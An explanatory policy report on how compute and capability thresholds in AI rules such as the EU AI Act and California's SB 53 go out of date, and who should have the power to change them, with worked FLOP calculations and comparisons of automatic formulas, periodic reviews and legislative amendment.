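# Who should be allowed to change the capability metrics written into AI rules

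## What capability metrics do in AI rules and how they can be changed

A capability metric is a quantity that a law or company policy uses to measure or approximate how capable an AI model is. The rule sets a threshold, the value of the metric at which obligations begin. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, the metric is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. AI changes quickly, so a threshold that made sense when a legislature wrote it may cover the wrong models a few years later, and somebody needs the power to change it. Legislatures, governments, agencies, standards bodies and AI companies each hold some of that power today, and any of them could use it to serve their own interests.

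### A model just under the threshold

In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a language model trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but only 49 billion of them are active for any one token. A standard formula, explained below, puts the model's training compute at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which is 3% below the EU threshold.

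The 3% matters to DeepSeek because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models). The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do this up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

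DeepSeek could also lose an exemption. It published the model's weights (trained parameters) under the permissive MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The Act exempts open-source models from certain obligations, but the exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

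If the EU lowered the threshold to 9 × 10²⁴, V4-Pro would come under all of these duties without any change to the model. If the EU raised it to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommend, DeepSeek could train a model with ten times the compute before reaching it. On 27 July 2026, the consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still set the threshold at 10²⁵. A model below the threshold can still be covered, because the same article allows the Commission to designate a smaller model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

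Similar cases preceded V4-Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI names two models, Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B, whose developers used just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How to count training compute

FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP per second measures speed; the law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

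C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes roughly two (one multiplication and one addition), and working backward to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

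Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Every parameter is active, so the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. For V4-Pro, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of N. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times the threshold, but that figure would include operations that the computer never carried out.

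The other common method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the example of a small model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission allows for this by accepting any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. V4-Pro's 3% margin is a tenth of that permitted error.

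The 9.7 × 10²⁴ figure also covers only pre-training, the long first run on general text. Developers then improve the model with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This post-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of it took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3 405B, and Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), knew of no large model above about 14%. But DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for R1, its earlier reasoning model, on post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. If V4-Pro's post-training used more than roughly 3% as much compute as its pre-training, the total would be over the threshold.

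### The metrics now in force

| Rule | Metric | Threshold | What begins there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, plus the developer's annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; the heaviest duties also need more than $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; above the revenue figure, a published safety framework |
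| Company safety frameworks | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | A capability threshold, such as real help to a novice building a biological weapon | Extra safeguards that the company has set for itself |

Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. SB 53 includes it to keep the heaviest duties off small firms, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same $500 million figure, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Company safety frameworks, in which developers publish which capabilities trigger which safeguards, come closest to measuring danger.

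### Why rules use a stand-in

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but they see practical problems with testing every model for the abilities that worry legislators, such as hacking, and regulating the ones that fail. A capability test needs a trained model, and a count of users needs one already on the market, whereas a developer can work out training compute before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so the threshold mostly spares universities and small companies. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model if it uses the same methods, which makes cheating difficult.

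Training compute is quite a good stand-in for a model's general quality, but a much worse one for any particular ability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with fewer errors in predicting the next token. They also cite an experiment in which researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% by training it on carefully made examples. This took only about 2% more compute, so a regulator tracking compute would not have noticed the improvement.

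CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, goes further and doubts whether training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, sign of risk. Heim and Koessler would accept much of this. They want compute used only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, with capability tests deciding which safeguards a model needs. A mistake at the filter stage would then mean that a developer does some unneeded paperwork or that the regulator misses a model it should have examined. CERRE's objection is stronger where crossing the threshold immediately brings heavier duties, and the EU's duties go beyond notification.

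### What an amendment can change

The most obvious way to amend a metric is to change its threshold. The Commission did this while drafting its guidelines, which also use compute to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the threshold rose from 10²² FLOP in the preliminary version to 10²³ in the final one.

A change to the counting rule, the instructions for measuring the metric, is less visible. The Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model, developers must count the compute used to produce private data, including any data they later discarded. They need not count the compute used to produce publicly accessible synthetic data, because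 such data may be impossible to distinguish from other material online.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and to get them the developer had another model of the same size generate ten trillion and kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, so the ten trillion took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's rule counts that compute too, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the threshold. If the developer publishes all the synthetic data, the total falls back to 9 × 10²⁴.

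Under other proposed rules, the model would never have crossed the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating a stock of text with another model does neither. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because post-training made up such a small share of the total, a reason that R1 has since weakened. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a separate covered model.

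V4-Pro shows how much such details can matter. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The Commission says developers need not count the compute used to train the "parent" models in distillation, so DeepSeek can leave out the compute it used to train the experts. If the rule included that compute, V4-Pro would stay below the threshold only if training the experts and the rest of post-training together took less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

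The Commission can amend or withdraw these guidelines after its own review, and it warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. Changing the threshold number requires a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Either change can move a model across the threshold, so a safeguard that covers only the number leaves the Commission a fair amount of room to change which models fall above it.

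A rule-maker can also replace the metric or add another to it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to prepare from the start for changes to the metric itself as well as to its value. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. When the Commission raised its general-purpose compute figure to 10²³, it also added a criterion about the kinds of output a model produces, as Bird & Bird explain. A model built only to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even if it exceeds the compute figure, because its purpose is so narrow.

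Finally, the duties can change while the metric and its threshold stay the same. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, report how they protected their models and share the results of safety tests. The same threshold could have triggered a licence requirement or a one-page form instead. President Trump revoked the order, which ended the duties without anyone changing the threshold. In the EU, the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026, while the threshold stayed the same.

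### Stale metrics and convenient redefinitions

A metric is stale when it, or its threshold, no longer picks out the models the rule was written for. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that many models probably exceed the EU threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer can reach frontier capabilities (those of the most capable models of the day) with less compute. Leaving the threshold unchanged in that situation imposes duties on some ordinary models and leaves out some powerful ones.

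Whether a metric is out of date depends on its purpose. The EU's aim for its 10²⁵ threshold is not entirely clear, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues ask whether the threshold should identify the first models to reach a new scale, so that regulators learn what is coming, or cover every model with a given level of ability. If regulators want early warning, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. It should fall if they want to hold the level of ability constant, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

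A convenient redefinition is a change that somebody makes to a metric because it suits them, not because the new version measures capability better. Governments and companies might both want one, and it could loosen a rule or tighten it. A government courting investment could raise a threshold to spare a local company, and a government in a trade dispute could lower one to catch a foreign company's model. A developer might press for a counting rule that leaves out the technique it relies on most. An established company could support a stricter threshold if its smaller competitors would find the duties harder to meet.

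A convenient change and a justified one can look identical. Erben and colleagues want to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and because regulators can examine only so many models properly. These are respectable reasons, but a developer with a model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or an agency that wanted less work would also welcome the amendment and could make the same arguments for it.

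## How fast the metrics go out of date and whether a formula can update them

A rule-maker can check part of the case for an amendment by working out how outdated the metric has become since it was last set. For training compute, that means measuring how fast the largest training runs are growing and how fast better methods are reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

### Two years of drift

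Training compute for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

Efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold.

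Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when the world's largest training run used 10²⁶, so the threshold is one tenth of the largest run. If the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year, after two years it will be 16 to 25 times bigger, or 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the threshold will be between 1/160 and 1/250 of it. To get back to one tenth, the regulator would have to raise the threshold to at least 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

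Over the same two years, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency cuts the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of nine. A developer can now build a model as capable as the ones the regulator had in mind with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the regulator would have to lower the threshold to that figure to keep covering such models.

The two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of between 144 and 225, so a compromise somewhere in the middle would do neither job.

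Training compute may not keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so growth could slow once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

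### How many models a fixed threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. An undated count by Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵.

Forecasts of how many models will exceed the EU threshold vary widely. Erben and colleagues made predictions for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from a low of 25 models to a high of 2,007. An agency could hardly use these forecasts to decide how many staff to hire.

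Kumar and Manning get a narrower range by starting from the world's supply of AI compute. They assume this supply grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers spend 30% to 40% of it on training models they release. They divide the training compute among large and small models in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

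A separate projection by Epoch AI is broadly consistent with this. The first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising a threshold tenfold only halves the number of models it covers by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues want to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and have it cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the forecasts are right, the new threshold would cover several times that many within a few years, and the regulator would have to raise it again.

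None of these figures is the number of models the EU must supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act does not cover models offered only in other jurisdictions, such as China, and may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total. The database behind the forecast also leaves out many lesser-known models, so the count is least reliable for thresholds far below the frontier.

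### Powerful models below the threshold

Outsiders also have to guess how much compute was used to train many models. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark results. This works if developers are about equally efficient, but it overstates the compute used by more efficient developers.

Anthropic appears to be such a developer. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

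So most of the year's Claude models fell below the threshold in California's SB 53. McCandlish gave a ceiling rather than a number for each model, so the largest ones could be above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that several of its mid-sized Opus models used less.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI systems to speed up the search for more. IT之家 reports that he wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and the pace of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a training run. Anthropic now recommends a compute threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which he says would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders can't check that comparison.

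Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model without starting from a better pre-trained one. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

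Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing one pre-trained model and improving it with post-training that took little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time. The o3 comparison is a sign of reuse, but it doesn't show whether the post-training took little compute. If it took a lot, a threshold that counts post-training compute would still register it.

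A training threshold does not count the compute a model uses when it runs (inference), however carefully a regulator writes the counting rule. A model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, and both tend to improve the result. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it uses about 10¹¹ FLOP to generate each token, or 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If a user has the model make a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the total is 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times as much, but the model's training compute does not change.

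Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't solve this. Those hundred attempts come to a ten-millionth of the EU threshold, so even very heavy use of the model would hardly change the sum. The total across all users would be large, but would mostly measure how popular the model is. With an open model like V4-Pro, the developer doesn't know how much compute other people use to run it.

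*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the threshold in the EU Act nor the one in the revoked US order covers inference. Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the resources for this kind of use are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

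### Capability tests age too

Testing what a model can do would catch gains from any of these sources, but tests go out of date too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

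In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled about every four months. At that rate, a model that manages one-hour tasks would be followed a year later by one that manages eight-hour tasks, and a test with tasks of up to eight hours could no longer distinguish that successor from a much stronger model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

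The new tasks are longer and harder to mark. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research idea is good. In one of METR's additions, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such results are informative, but a developer whose score triggers heavier duties would have more grounds to dispute it if it depended on a person's opinion.

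A law that set its threshold at a time horizon of, say, 40 hours would also depend on METR's choice of tasks. If METR replaced them, a model's score could change while the number in the law stayed the same. Changing the counting rule for compute creates the same problem, but here an outside organisation would make the change.

Pretraining loss goes out of date more slowly than many benchmarks. Lorica observes that it has continued to track progress while they have become obsolete, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their models. But it does not measure what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning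 instead.

Developers could also manipulate a model's measured pre-training loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next, so one Z in the test text would make this model's loss infinite. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but might miss an unusual choice of training data that had a similar effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a limit of this kind, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would favour it much more if it also kept laboratories from stockpiling unused algorithmic improvements.

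### Tying the threshold to the largest run

If the numbers go out of date this quickly, a legislature could write a formula into the law that updates the threshold automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU Act contains no such formula, although the Act does provide for updates.

A simple formula sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold today would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator's workload would be much steadier than under a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

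If a formula set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, the developer with the largest run would control the threshold. Suppose a company announces that it has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ that day, and the rule no longer covers a competitor's model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or the company's own older models of that size. These models are still as capable as before, and people can still misuse them in the same ways.

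The company could also train the model without announcing it, which would keep the threshold low and leave its smaller competitors with duties they would otherwise escape. Nobody would pay for a training run of that size just to move a threshold, but choosing when to announce one costs almost nothing. If the regulator accepted compute estimates to within 30%, as the European Commission does now, the company with the largest run could also raise everybody's threshold by up to 30% by overestimating the compute it used.

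Secrecy may already be affecting the public record. The largest run in Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 is Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from there would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ after three years, six times the estimate for Grok 4. The largest runs may have grown more slowly than the trend, or developers may not have disclosed them, and an index tied to the largest known run would be the same in either case.

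### Covering the top N models

A law could instead cover a set number of models, such as the 15 trained with the most compute. The regulator would then know its workload exactly, and one enormous training run would remove only one other model from the list.

A list of the five models trained with the most compute might have entries at 50, 30, 20, 12 and 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If one developer then releases two versions of a new model, trained with 40 and 35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the models at 12 and 10 drop off the list even though they haven't changed. A developer with several large models could fill most of the list by itself. The regulator could prevent this by counting only each developer's largest model, but then it would need another rule for the other models.

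Planning is difficult under a top-N rule too. A developer can calculate its own training compute before it starts a run, but it can't know what its competitors will release during the run. The number of dangerous models may also differ from the number the rule covers. If 40 models could help somebody build a biological weapon, a top-15 rule would leave out 25 of them.

### Adjusting for efficiency

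Neither of these formulas accounts for better algorithms, but "effective compute" is meant to. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which gives the compute an older method would have needed for the same result. Lawmakers could choose a base year and set the threshold as the FLOP needed with that year's methods.

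With a threefold yearly gain, the formula multiplies the compute of a model trained two years after the base year by nine. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then count as 1.8 × 10²⁵ and exceed a threshold of 10²⁵, while the same run in the base year would count as 2 × 10²⁴ and stay below it. This is an advantage over lowering the threshold, which would bring in many older and weaker models.

The table uses the earlier example of the regulator who set a threshold of 10²⁵ when the largest run was 10²⁶. It compares the results for two models trained two years later.

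| Rule | Threshold for a new model after two years | New model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | New model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
| One tenth of the largest run | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
| Effective compute, threefold yearly gain | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Covered | Covered |

The model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in base-year terms. That is more than four times the largest run when the regulator set the threshold, yet the one-tenth index would still not cover the model.

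The weakness of effective compute is the conversion factor, because estimates of it vary widely. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the factor is eight over two years, while Amodei's guess of fourfold a year gives 16. Some estimates are far higher. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* looks at how quickly later developers can reproduce an ability that others have already reached. One participant in the discussion thought yearly falls of 16- to 26-fold in the cost of reaching a benchmark score seemed reasonable but overstated algorithmic progress.

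If the formula used the estimate of 16-fold a year, the threshold for a new model would fall from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP in two years. That is below the 10²³ at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. With the 60-fold estimate, the threshold would fall to about 3 × 10²¹. Choosing among these estimates would give someone far more influence over which models the law covers than the power to double or halve the threshold.

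A single factor may not suit all models. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. A factor measured at the frontier would therefore overstate the gains in a small developer's model. It would be too low for a developer that is more efficient than the rest of the industry, as Anthropic believes it is. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains that Epoch's threefold estimate concerns the compute needed to reach a given loss in next-token prediction, so it leaves out improvements in post-training.

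The rate of progress assumed in a formula could change soon after a legislature wrote it into law. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower loss, so this isn't a direct measure of efficiency. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Somebody would have to keep revising the conversion factor, so even with a formula, a person would still need the power to change the metric.

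### Automatic updates, periodic reviews and continuous assessment

Erben and colleagues compare an automatic rule with two arrangements in which people decide. They object to the automatic rule mainly because a threshold tied to the largest runs may miss efficiency gains. They add that developers would struggle to plan around a moving threshold, and that leading laboratories could time their disclosures to influence it.

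Under periodic review, the regulator would reconsider the threshold once or twice a year after consulting companies and technical experts. It could weigh evidence that no formula includes, such as test results for the models already covered and how many more its staff can examine. But developers would know the review dates and could schedule a training run or an announcement around them. If a breakthrough came shortly after a review, the regulator would not respond until the next one, months later.

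Continuous assessment would give the job to a standing expert body that could act at any time. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this arrangement because permanent staff would build up expertise, follow changes in the relationship between compute and capability, and respond quickly to a breakthrough. They acknowledge that it needs a lot of institutional capacity and strong rules on transparency and accountability. Developers could face new duties without much warning, and might try to sway the experts by revealing abilities they never meant to release.

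Strategic disclosure is therefore a problem for all of these arrangements, not a reason to choose one over another. The choice depends more on whom one trusts to move the threshold. An automatic index lets the largest developer move it, while continuous assessment lets officials move it whenever they like. Erben and colleagues say their preferred body would need procedural safeguards, but they don't specify how those should be designed.

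They also recommend reviews twice a year, which a standing body could carry out. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. Between reviews, the regulator could publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that a developer planning a training run of two to six months would have some idea of the rules that will apply when the run ends. An emergency procedure could deal with sudden breakthroughs, and a minimum period between changes would prevent constant adjustment.

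With growth of fourfold a year, the largest run doubles in size between six-monthly reviews. If a regulator sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest run on the day of a review, it will be one twentieth by the next review and cover more models than intended. Erben and colleagues therefore advise allowing for the next doubling when setting the threshold. It would then start at one fifth of the largest run and fall to one tenth by the next review, but it would miss some models in the first months.

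Any delay between the decision and its legal effect adds to the growth the regulator must allow for. If a new threshold takes six months to come into force and then has to last another six, the regulator must plan for fourfold growth from the day it decides. If the process takes two years, the regulator must plan for at least sixteenfold growth before the threshold applies.

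## Leaving every change to the legislature

The simplest arrangement, and usually the slowest, is to require a new law for every change to the threshold. California chose this arrangement in 2025 after considering two faster ones. A 2024 bill would have let a new state board update which models the law covered, and an early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. Under the final version of SB 53, a state department recommends changes, but only the Legislature can change the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

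### How the Legislature kept the power

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, applied to models that used 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. A Board of Frontier Models would have updated that scope by regulation, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology.

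Newsom then appointed the expert group whose report advised policymakers to plan for changes to both the threshold and the metric. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, included a way to do this in his next bill. The provision appears in an earlier analysis by the same committee, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July. It would have allowed the Attorney General to adopt a regulation updating the definition of a "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Without such a regulation, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶.

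The Attorney General could have used this power only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or ones well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to this limit when it defended the clause.

The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations agreed that the rules had to adapt, but argued that major policy decisions belong to the Legislature. They did not want an official without expertise in the subject to have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who the law covered. They also pointed out that the draft allowed annual regulations but didn't require them, so an Attorney General could have looked at the definition only once every five years. The coalition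 thought that an annual review by a legislative committee, or a reference in the law to future national or international tests of capability, might work better.

"Unfettered" was an exaggeration, because the draft set limits. A better reason for caution is that the same draft let only the Attorney General sue developers for penalties. One official would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue, and could have written the definition with a particular company in mind.

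Wiener's amendments of 5 September removed the clause. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists this among 13 ways the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Staff didn't record which opponent had asked for it, but the coalition made exactly this objection in its July letter, and the issue doesn't appear in the passages staff quoted from its September letter.

The amendments gave the Department of Technology the job of advising the Legislature and ensured that no official could change the definition alone. They did little to answer the complaint about expertise, because the Department's usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's own IT projects.

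### What the Department must weigh

Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the Department to recommend whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027, with another every year after that. The Department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, following any federal definition as far as the purposes of California's law allow
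- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer

Training compute can be determined earlier than the results of capability tests, and it is simpler and easier for outsiders to verify. If the Department wanted the law to cover the efficient models that now fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, it could meet all three criteria by recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would struggle to meet them with a test of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities.

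According to the September analysis, the Department may recommend criteria based on capabilities. However, the five considerations make such criteria harder to justify. None of the considerations addresses how well a definition identifies dangerous models. That is covered only by a general instruction that the definitions should reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form and said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. On 7 August, the page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California's register of agency reports listed no filed report. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, still included which companies to cover among the choices facing California.

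Anthropic disclosed some of the most useful evidence, about the compute behind its Claude models, six months after the Department's consultation closed and four weeks before the report is due. The Department can still consider this evidence, because the law requires it to assess recent developments, but it has little time to do so.

### From evidence to a new threshold

The Legislature can ignore the report, because section 22757.14 doesn't require a hearing, a bill or a vote. If legislators want to act, they have to get a bill through committees and a floor vote in both houses, and then the governor can sign or veto it. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year. Legislators can avoid that wait by passing an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

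The table estimates how long a change based on the first report would take. The last row applies the four- to fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs.

| Step | Usual course | Fast course with an urgency bill |
|---|---|---|
| Department stops taking comments | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Report reaches the Legislature | By 1 January 2027 | By 1 January 2027 |
| A legislator introduces a bill | January or February 2027 | Early January 2027 |
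| Both houses pass it | September 2027 | Late March 2027 |
| Governor signs it | September or October 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| New threshold takes effect | 1 January 2028 | Early April 2027 |
| Time since comments closed | 19 months | About 10 months |
| Growth in the largest run since then | 9- to 13-fold | 3- to 4-fold |

The fast course is realistic if few people object. Wiener added the main duties on AI developers to SB 53 on 8 July 2025, and Newsom signed the bill 83 days later, on 29 September. The Legislature could move even faster by acting before the Department reports, since any member can propose a new threshold at any time.

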